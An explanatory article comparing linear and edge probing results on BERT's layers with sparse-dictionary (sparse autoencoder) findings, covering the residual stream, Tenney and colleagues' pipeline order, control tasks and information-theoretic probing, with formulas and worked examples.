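# Layer by layer: what sparse dictionaries confirm and overturn in the probing results on BERT

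## What do a probe and a sparse dictionary each measure at a layer?

A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transforms them through a stack of layers, the last of which predicts a word. Training determines what the vectors in between represent. Researchers have long wanted to know how this information changes from layer to layer, for instance whether early layers represent a word's grammatical category and only later ones represent what a pronoun refers to. They have studied this most closely in BERT, a model that Google released in 2018.

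A probe is a small classifier trained on the vectors at a layer to predict a label such as "noun". A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, learned without labels, that represents each vector at a layer as a sum of a few of them. The best-known result came from probes. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional text-processing pipeline, from part of speech through syntax and semantic roles to coreference. Researchers began using sparse dictionaries later, mostly on other types of models.

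### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries for BERT). Each token gets a starting vector, called its embedding. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two sizes of the model in *BERT*. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

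Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs one vector of the same length per token. Attention adds information from other tokens' vectors to each token's vector. A feed-forward network, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately. By convention, layer 0 is the embedding, before attention has added any context.

Both components add to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving normalisation aside, each step is

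$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l),$$

where $F$ is the contribution of the component. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything that the earlier layers have added. This is why information tends to persist. If layer 3 adds a direction that marks a word as a noun, that term is still in the sum at layer 10 unless something in between adds its negative. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do exactly this.) So finding a property at layer 10 says little about whether layer 10 had any part in computing it.

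The argument must be qualified for BERT, because Elhage and colleagues worked with toy models of a different type and set normalisation aside. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. As Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, BERT applies it after each addition, $x_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}(x_l + F(x_l))$, so it transforms the whole accumulated vector twice in every layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a different arrangement as the current standard, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))$, which normalises only the input to each component and does not change the accumulated vector itself. An early contribution can survive in BERT too, but the direction that marks nouns may differ slightly between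 layer 3 and layer 10.

Persistence is only partial, even in models that leave the total alone. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) tests this directly on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by applying a dictionary for layer 8, unchanged, to other layers. The dictionary leaves 14% of the variance unexplained at layer 8, 25% at layer 9, 30% at layer 7 and 77% at layer 4. At layer 10 the figure is 138%, which is worse than guessing the average vector every time. A bad reconstruction shows that the vectors do not have the form the dictionary fits, but the information may still be there.

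### Encoder and decoder-only models

BERT is an encoder model, so each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it. To train it, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and had the model predict the originals. GPT-2, Llama and Gemma are decoder-only models trained to predict the next token, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

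BERT and decoder-only models differ in ways that matter for any comparison by layer. Take the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", an example from *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019). In BERT, the vector at "Disney" can draw on "global brand" from the first layer on. In a decoder-only model, that vector depends only on the first five words, however many layers follow, and whatever the rest of the sentence reveals about Disney can appear only at later positions. The top layers also support different predictions, since BERT is trained to predict the word at a masked position and a decoder-only model is trained to predict the next word. Researchers have trained most sparse dictionaries on decoder-only models, so a disagreement with the probing results on BERT could come from the difference in models as easily as from the difference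 in methods.

### The linguistic labels

Probing needs text that people have already annotated. The BERT results depend on six kinds of label, shown here applied to the Disney sentence.

| Label | What it states | In the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The grammatical category of a word | "brand" is a noun |
| Constituent | The type of phrase that a run of words forms | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
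| Dependency | The grammatical relation of a word to the word it depends on | "it" is the nominal subject of "brand" |
| Named entity | The kind of thing that a name refers to | "Disney" is an organisation |
| Semantic role | The part that a phrase plays in what a verb expresses | "The important thing about Disney" is ARG1 of "is" |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Disney" and "it" do |

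The dependency entry treats "it" as the subject of "brand", not of "is". Tenney, Xia and colleagues follow the same convention in their example "Atmosphere is always fun", where "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun". The numbered semantic roles are clearest with a verb of action. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is ARG0, the agent, and John is ARG1, the patient. With "is", nobody acts on anybody, so the number is a safer guide than the word "Agent" beside it in Tenney, Xia and colleagues' table of examples.

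Some labels depend on more of the sentence than others. "Brand" is usually a noun, so a word list would label it correctly. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found 89% of part-of-speech tags correct at layer 0 of BERT. "It" could in principle refer to Disney or to the important thing, and a word list doesn't show which.

### What a probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked with image classifiers, but their linear probe carries over to text without change. It takes the vector $h$ at one layer and computes

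$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each label and one column for each number in $h$. Multiplying a row by $h$ gives a raw score for that label, $b$ shifts the scores, and the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. With 17 parts of speech and BERT-base, $W$ is 17 by 768, and for the vector at "brand" a good probe puts most of the probability on "noun". Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct labels. The researcher then scores the probe on examples it was not trained on and repeats the process at the next layer. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers at many places in the model.

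What the thermometer registers is how easily a linear classifier can separate the labels, which is not the same as how much information is there. If $Y$ is computed from $X$ and $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then $Z$ cannot carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ does:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Alain and Bengio found that probe error in ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The deeper layers held no more information about the image than the pixels did, but they held it in a form the probe could use more easily.

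The inequality applies to the vectors of a whole sentence taken together, but the vector at a single token can gain information in later layers because attention brings it in from other positions. If a coreference score rises from one layer to the next, we can't tell from the score alone whether information about "Disney" has just reached the token "it" or was already there and has become easier to decode.

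A probe's score depends on more than the layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$, a function of the probe $g$, the model $f$, the model's training data and the probe's data, so changing the probe changes the score. Tenney, Xia and colleagues, for example, pool the vectors inside one or two spans of text and pass the result through a two-layer MLP, which can pick up patterns that no linear probe would. They also give the probe the spans, so it only has to label a phrase such as "is a global brand", not find it.

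Every version of probing produces a score for a label that somebody chose beforehand, so a probe cannot measure a property that no annotator has marked.

### What a sparse dictionary measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual way to learn a sparse dictionary. In the basic form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

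$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is the vector from the model, with $d$ numbers, and $z$ has $n$ numbers, usually far more than $d$. In one comparison on GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, Gao and colleagues used 131,072. The ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each of the $n$ units is a latent: its entry in $z$ is its activation on the current token, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training minimises

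$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. It isn't enough on its own, because with more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to rebuild $x$ exactly. The second term, the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$, pushes most activations to zero, so only a few latents are active on each token.

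The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the others to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the SAE as selecting $K$ vectors out of $n$ and using their weighted sum to rebuild the input. A third variant, JumpReLU, keeps a latent active only if it exceeds a learned threshold. None of these methods requires a latent to be meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no interesting structure.

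For the token "brand", the dictionary outputs a short list of numbered, unlabelled latents with their activations. Someone has to look at the texts on which a latent is active and guess what they share. The shared property may be one that no linguist would have annotated. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes a latent at layer 8 of GPT-2 small that is active on 6–38% of tokens in the first 40 positions of a text and almost never afterwards, so it seems to track position rather than language.

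Explanations can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" got a high score. The quality of explanations also varies with depth, which complicates comparisons across layers. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which uses a language model to write the explanations, tested five depths of Gemma-2-9B and got its best scores 30% of the way up, with a distinct dip at 50%. If few latents in the middle layers seem clearly linguistic, the explainer might be the cause.

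Dictionaries for different layers do not share a numbering either. Latent 500 at layer 7 is unrelated to latent 500 at layer 8, so anyone who wants to follow a property up through the layers has to match latents first. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) uses three separate dictionaries to describe a single layer of a small model, one before the layer, one for the output of its MLP and one after the layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) instead trains one dictionary on all layers at once. Over a large sample of tokens, its latents tend to be active at several layers, and more so in larger models, as one would expect if information persists in the residual stream.

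### Four meanings of "where"

"Where is coreference in this model?" can mean four different things, and the later sections keep them apart.

The layer where BERT represents coreference can mean the first layer where coreference is recoverable, that is, where a probe does better than it could from the words alone. Tenney, Das and Pavlick warn against identifying this layer with classifiers that each have access to only one layer, since the information about a span may be spread over several layers, and higher layers may discard it. It can also mean the layer where coreference is easiest to read, where a simple probe scores best. That layer may be far above the one where coreference first becomes recoverable.

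With dictionaries the question becomes at which layers a latent for coreference exists. Gao and colleagues have a test for this kind of claim, which borrows from probing. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks they trained a tiny probe on every latent separately and kept the best result. A property can fail such a test and still be easy to probe, as a line of algebra shows. Let $w$ be a probe's row of weights for "noun" and $d_j$ the direction of latent $j$. If the reconstruction is good, the probe's raw score is roughly

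$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + \text{constant}.$$

A probe can add up small contributions from hundreds of latents at a layer, such as one for place names and another for nouns after "the". It could then recover "noun" even if no latent represents nouns in general.

A property can also be at a layer in the sense that the model uses it there. Neither a probe score nor a list of latents can show this, because both describe the vectors and not what the model does with them. Belinkov calls this gap between what a probe finds and what the model uses a main limitation of probing. Testing whether the model uses a property requires an intervention, in which researchers remove a direction from the vector, run the rest of the model, and check whether its predictions get worse.

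Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, counted and removed latents in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to a single human language. These latents were most numerous in the earliest and latest layers. Removing the two strongest at each layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly changed its predictions in others, but the damage was generally larger in the later layers. The interventions therefore point mainly to the later layers as the place where language identity matters, whereas the count points to both ends of the model. English was an exception, because removing its latents changed almost nothing at most layers even though the model handles English. Wong and colleagues suspect that what marks English is spread over many latents that their method does not pick out.

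## How did edge probing arrive at the pipeline order in BERT?

Tenney, Das and Pavlick presented their paper on the pipeline order in BERT at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2019. BERT was less than a year old, and researchers knew that it did well on language tasks but knew much less about how it did so.

The pipeline in the paper's title is an older way to build language software. One program tagged each word with its part of speech, another parsed the tagged sentence, and others labelled names, assigned semantic roles and linked pronouns to their referents, each using the output of the programs before it. BERT has no such modules, and its training text carries no grammatical labels. If its layers make the same kinds of information available in the same order, that order must come from training on plain text.

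### One question format for eight tasks

The tests came from the group's earlier paper. Tenney, Xia and colleagues wanted to score very different kinds of annotation with a single type of probe, so they broke every annotation into separate questions of the same form: which labels apply to a given span of text or pair of spans? They called the method edge probing because they treated each labelled span or pair as an edge in a graph. A part-of-speech question is about one span, a single word, while a coreference question is about two, such as "Disney" and "it", and has a yes-or-no answer.

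Six of the eight tasks use the labels described in the previous section. The other two are semantic proto-roles and relation classification. Proto-roles split a role such as "agent" into finer properties, such as whether "it" in "It endorsed the White House strategy" was aware of what it was doing. Relation classification asks how two things in a sentence are connected, for instance whether water pressure caused a burst.

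The probe processes each question in three steps.

1. It multiplies the vector of every token in a span by a learned matrix, which reduces it to 256 numbers. With two spans there are two matrices, so the probe can extract different information from a verb and from its object.
2. It takes a weighted sum of the vectors inside each span, with learned weights, so that a span of any length becomes one vector.
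3. It passes the one or two span vectors through a two-layer MLP, which outputs a separate probability for each label. Several labels can apply at once, as proto-roles require.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so a correct prediction about "Disney" and "it" must rely on what BERT has already encoded in the vectors at those words.

All tasks share one metric, the micro-averaged F1 score. It pools the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) over all labels and examples:

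$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Pooling gives frequent labels more weight than rare ones. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in the amount of training data, even though they share a metric. OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, supplies the data for five of the tasks, including 2.1 million training labels for part of speech. The larger of the two proto-role datasets has 7,600 training pairs, and the relation dataset has 6,900.

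Tenney, Xia and colleagues compared three kinds of input from BERT-large: the embeddings alone, the embeddings joined to the top layer, and a learned mixture of all layers. The scores below are F1 on test data, and the last column is the mixture's score minus the embeddings' score.

| Task | Embeddings only | Embeddings and top layer | Mixture of all layers | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
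| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 80.1 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 91.5 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Named entities | 91.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 88.2 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 75.7 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles (larger dataset) | 79.6 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

A probe limited to the embeddings and the top layer loses 6.9 points on constituents compared with the full mixture, but only 1.8 on coreference. Tenney, Xia and colleagues concluded that the most relevant information lies in the intermediate layers. The table can't show which ones, a question the second paper took up.

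### Two measures of depth

Tenney, Das and Pavlick applied the same eight tasks and probe to frozen copies of BERT-base and BERT-large. They measured depth in two ways.

One measure uses the mixture itself. For each task the probe's input at token $i$ is

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a),$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers. The list $a$ has one free number per layer, and the softmax turns these numbers into positive mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ that sum to one. The factor $\gamma$ only sets the overall scale. Training adjusts $a$, $\gamma$ and the probe together. Tenney, Das and Pavlick took a high weight as evidence that a layer holds more information about the task, and they summarised the weights by their centre of gravity:

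$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}.$$

In a 24-layer model, a centre of gravity of 12 can come from equal weights on layers 0 to 24 or from all the weight being on layer 12. To tell these cases apart, the paper also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from a uniform distribution, which is zero when all weights are equal and grows as they concentrate on fewer layers.

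Mixing weights are parameters of the probe. They don't tell us after how many layers a probe can label a given phrase correctly. For that, Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained a series of cumulative probes. The probe $P^{(0)}$ gets only the embeddings, $P^{(1)}$ gets a mixture of the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to $P^{(L)}$, which gets everything. For BERT-large this means 25 probes per task. The differential score is what one more layer adds:

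$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}).$$

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

This is roughly the layer at which the probe gets an example right, among examples that need at least one layer. The description is approximate because F1 is not an average over examples, so Tenney, Das and Pavlick call the result a pseudo-expectation.

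### An invented example

Suppose a model has four layers and the cumulative probes for two tasks score as follows.

| Highest layer available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 80 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Task B | 60 | 66 | 70 | 76 | 80 |

For task A the differential scores are 10, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 16. The expected layer is

$$\frac{1\cdot 10 + 2\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 1}{16} = \frac{25}{16} \approx 1.6.$$

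For task B they are 6, 4, 6 and 4, and the expected layer is

$$\frac{1\cdot 6 + 2\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 6 + 4\cdot 4}{20} = \frac{48}{20} = 2.4.$$

By this metric, the model resolves task A earlier than task B. The divergence from uniform is about 0.40 for A and 0.02 for B (with natural logarithms), so A has a fairly definite location and B has hardly any. Perfectly even gains would give 2.5, so the 2.4 for task B reflects steady improvement through the whole model, not a particular change between layers 2 and 3.

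The expected layer ignores the score at layer 0. A task C with scores of 95, 95, 95, 95 and 96 would have an expected layer of 4, the highest possible, because its only gain comes at the top, even though the embeddings alone nearly solve it. If task A scored 80, 90, 94, 96 and then 95, the last gain would be −1 and the expected layer would drop to 20/15, or about 1.3. Tenney, Das and Pavlick saw such drops in the last one or two layers. They attributed them to uninformative layers giving the probe distracting input to overfit.

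The two metrics can also give different results for the same task. If the full probe for task A put weights of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 on layers 0 to 4, its centre of gravity would be 2.25, well above the expected layer of 1.6. Adding layer 1 brings the largest gain, but a probe with access to all the layers may put more weight on layers 2 and 3, where the same information might be easier to use.

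### The results on BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that information becomes available in BERT-large in the order part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference, with basic syntactic information in lower layers and the information needed for coreference in higher ones. They described the trend as consistent across both metrics. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reaffirmed the findings on BERT-base but contested the reading of them as a pipeline.

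Named entities have a less clear place in the order. Tenney, Das and Pavlick left them out of the sequence in an early abstract but put them between parsing and semantic roles in the published one. The expected layer for entities is low because the probe can label many names correctly once it has layer 1. The remaining gains are spread over many later layers, and the paper suggests they may come from finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or to a place with a government.

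Two of the eight tasks, proto-roles and relations, have no position in the sequence. Their mixing weights are close to uniform and their scores keep rising through nearly all layers, so they resemble task B. The syntactic tasks have more concentrated weights and gains. Tenney, Das and Pavlick concluded that syntactic information is easier to localise than semantic information. They left open whether BERT has trouble representing the right abstractions for the semantic tasks or whether semantic information is harder to localise in any model.

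The problem is worse for proto-roles because the gains are small. In the earlier suite, context added 6.2 points on the larger dataset, or about a quarter of a point per layer over 24 layers. Tenney, Xia and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way for a score on that dataset. The expected layer for this task therefore averages many steps that are each smaller than the uncertainty of the scores.

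The two metrics also place the tasks at very different depths. For many tasks in BERT-large the differential scores are highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shortcuts that let a probe guess many cases from shallow statistics, so that only the hard cases need the later layers.

The earlier suite makes this plausible, though it tested ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. Tenney, Xia and colleagues compared ELMo with a baseline probe that had only context-free word vectors and a filter spanning two words on each side. The baseline matched ELMo on constituents. Averaged over the tasks, it closed 79% of the gap between the word vectors alone and the full model. For relations, a list of the words in the sentence was enough to close more than 70% of the gap. A word such as "caused" reveals a cause-effect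 relation without the semantic reasoning the task was meant to require.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick also noticed that the highest mixing weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score. This fits what the two metrics measure. A layer's differential score measures what the layer adds to the information the probe could already get from lower layers, so it tends to be high where a property first becomes recoverable. Mixing weights are highest for the layers from which the trained probe can best read all its examples, including the hard ones. Since information persists in the residual stream, a high weight on layer 15 may largely reflect contributions from much earlier layers. Because the two metrics give different layer numbers, "part of speech is in the early layers" describes its order relative to the other tasks, not a fixed layer.

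BERT-base shows the same general order in half as many layers. The tasks keep roughly the same relative positions, so a property that peaks halfway up BERT-base also tends to peak halfway up BERT-large. Tenney, Das and Pavlick call this a stretching effect. It is evidence that each kind of analysis doesn't take a fixed number of layers, because if it did, the analysis would end at the same layer number in both models.

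### Easy words and single sentences

The averages don't show that, for some tasks, a probe gets most answers right before the first layer. In the development set of OntoNotes, the part set aside for checking models, a probe tags 89% of words with the correct part of speech from the embeddings alone (layer 0). These words have almost no influence on the expected layer, which starts counting at layer 1. The paper's placement of part of speech early in BERT therefore describes only the remaining words, roughly a tenth of the total.

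Because so many labels are this easy, Tenney, Das and Pavlick used a heuristic to find ambiguous sentences and followed the cumulative probes through them layer by layer. One of the sentences begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". The named-entity probe first labels "toronto" as a geopolitical entity (the city) and later as an organisation (the baseball team). According to their conference poster, the semantic-role probe settles on ARG1, the thing that "he" beat, by layer 2 or 3, and the entity label changes between layers 3 and 7. In this sentence, the higher-level label is stable before the lower-level one, which reverses the pipeline order.

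The other sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical". "China Today" is the name of a broadcaster, but "today" usually refers to a day, so the probes first label it a common noun, a date and an expression of time. The part of speech changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changes to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The agent role becomes a candidate only in layers 6 to 9. These labels change in pipeline order, so "toronto" is the better example of an inversion.

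The early abstract said that BERT "occasionally inverts the order", and the published one says that it "can and often does adjust this pipeline dynamically". Neither "occasionally" nor "often" is based on a count, since the sentences came from a search for ambiguous cases. The examples also don't show that the role of "toronto" caused the change in its entity type. The probes for each task were trained separately, and a new piece of context could have changed both outputs independently.

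Tenney, Das and Pavlick acknowledged that a probe can miss a pattern that is present, and that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it. They recommended combining probes with studies of the model's behaviour. Later summaries that describe BERT as "doing" part-of-speech tagging in its lower layers go beyond the paper's evidence.

### Ten tasks on whole sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, presented at the same conference. They probed BERT-base with ten tasks about whole sentences, training a separate classifier on a single vector from each layer, the one at the special token that BERT places before the text. They summarised the results as a hierarchy in which the lower layers capture surface properties such as sentence length, the middle layers capture syntax,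 and the upper layers capture meaning.

The table gives their scores at the first layer, the best layer and the last.

| Group | What the probe must detect | Layer 1 | Best score (layer) | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 93.9 | 96.2 (3) | 69.5 |
| Surface | Which words the sentence contains | 24.9 | 69.8 (4) | 49.1 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 35.9 | 41.3 (6) | 34.7 |
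| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level constituents | 63.6 | 84.1 (7) | 76.5 |
| Syntactic | Disturbed word order | 50.3 | 87.0 (9) | 86.4 |
| Semantic | Tense | 82.2 | 90.0 (9) | 89.5 |
| Semantic | Subject singular or plural | 77.6 | 88.1 (6) | 84.0 |
| Semantic | Object singular or plural | 76.7 | 82.2 (7) | 78.7 |
| Semantic | A noun or verb replaced at random | 49.9 | 65.2 (12) | 65.2 |
| Semantic | Two coordinated clauses swapped | 53.9 | 78.7 (9) | 74.9 |

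Both surface tasks peak by layer 4, and none of the other tasks peaks before layer 6. The syntactic and semantic tasks are much less clearly separated. The best layers average 7.3 for the three syntactic tasks and 8.6 for the five semantic ones, but subject number (singular or plural) peaks as early as syntax tree depth, and performance on tense barely changes from layer 5 upwards. Only the detection of a randomly replaced word peaks at the very top. The two number tasks count as semantic here, although many linguists would call number grammar, and moving them to the syntactic group would make the summary fit better.

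Using a single vector adds a delay that edge probing doesn't have, because information about the words must first reach the special token through attention. This probably explains why the word content score jumps from 24.9 at layer 1 to 65.0 at layer 2.

Jawahar and colleagues also ran every task on an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. For sentence length, the trained model beats the untrained one by at most 3.9 points, and at layer 12 it scores 21.4 points lower. Sentence length can be easily read from a network with random weights, so a high score for it in the lower layers is little evidence of what BERT learned. For top-level constituents, however, the trained model leads by 39.5 points at layer 7.

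The same paper locates phrase structure at a different depth when the method changes. Jawahar and colleagues built vectors for 3,000 short phrases and 500 other spans, grouped them by similarity without labels, and compared the groups with the phrase types. The agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was highest at layer 1, at 0.38, and fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 from layer 7 on. Yet their classifier for top-level constituents did best at layer 7. The tasks differ, since one concerns short phrases and the other the outline of a whole sentence. Grouping by similarity also works only if phrase type is among the most prominent differences between the vectors, whereas a trained classifier can find it among many others.

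Their experiment on subject-verb agreement holds the label fixed and varies only the difficulty. A classifier must predict from the vector at a masked verb whether the verb is singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun "cabinet" stands between the subject "keys" and the verb and differs in number from the subject, so it could mislead the classifier. On sentences without such a noun, the classifier scores 90.9 at layer 1, 94.4 at layer 4 and 95.7 at layer 8, its best. On sentences with one, it scores 40.4 at layer 1, which is worse than guessing, 53.0 at layer 4 and 75.7 at layer 8. Almost three-quarters of the total improvement on the easier sentences comes by layer 4, compared with little more than a third on the harder ones. A test set with more of the harder sentences would therefore have placed subject-verb agreement deeper in the same model.

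## Do the probe scores support a pipeline order?

The evidence for the pipeline order is the way trained probes' scores rise from one layer to the next. Those scores depend on what a probe can learn as well as on what BERT's vectors contain. Soon after Tenney and colleagues published the order, other researchers began to ask how much of a score comes from the probe. Later critics accepted the scores but disputed the calculation that converts them into layer depths.

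### Memorised words

A probe can label "brand" as a noun even if the word's vector doesn't encode part of speech, because it can identify the word from the vector and memorise its label from the training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how accurate a probe can be through memorisation alone by training it on a random label for each word.

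In their control task for part of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "brand" might always be a preposition. No language model can have learned such tags from text. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise the tag. For dependencies, where the probe must pick out the word that a given word depends on, each word in the vocabulary gets one of three arbitrary rules: it depends on itself, on the first word of the sentence, or on the last. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

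$$\text{Selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, not BERT. These are their scores on its first contextual layer, using MLPs with one hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
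| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP also learns nearly all the random ones. It predicts arbitrary dependency rules more accurately than real syntax. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowers its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and nearly quadruples selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, hardly helps. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representations it is given. They consider probes with hundreds of hidden units too large, and the edge probe's MLP has 256.

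Memorisation also affects comparisons between layers. From ELMo's first contextual layer to its second, the linear probe's score falls by 0.6 points on real tags, to 96.6, and by 6.0 points on random tags, to 65.2. Words are evidently harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this difference may explain the first layer's small lead on real tags, rather than a better representation of part of speech. BERT's lower layers are also the closest to its embeddings, so the same doubt applies to the early place of part of speech in the pipeline.

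Tenney and colleagues' cumulative design partly answers this. Every probe in their series has access to the embeddings, so the score at layer 0 already includes whatever a probe can achieve by memorising words. The expected layer is calculated only from the gains at layer 1 and above, which must come from context. But a strong probe can still infer part of the answer itself. If the vector at "love" contains traces of the neighbouring words, an MLP can learn that "love" after "to" is usually a verb, even if BERT has not computed this. Part of speech would then show an early gain, because a word or two of context is often enough to identify it. Control tasks can't detect this, because their random labels depend only on the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

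Accuracy on a control task also depends on the vectors, since the same linear probe scores 71.2 at one layer of ELMo and 65.2 at the next. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Researchers still use controls, but fit them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning instead of words, because position was the likely shortcut.

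### The same information at every layer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise that a probe should be weak. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a vector $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so under this definition a researcher should always use the best probe available, and whether the vectors contain the structure or the probe learned the task no longer matters.

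The same definition leads to an awkward theorem. Suppose that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. The vectors then determine the sentence $S$, at least in principle, and BERT has an inverse. Processing can't add information, so

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

The two ends are equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain sentence does.

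At layer 0, the vector for "it" is the same in every sentence. Attention in layer 1 reaches all the other tokens, so from there on the vector at "it" would, on this assumption, identify the whole sentence, and a perfect probe could read any label from it. All the gain on every task would come at layer 1, and the expected layer would be 1 for both part of speech and coreference. Tenney and colleagues could find an order only because real probes are imperfect. That order describes when a certain kind of classifier can use the information, which is different from when the information arrives.

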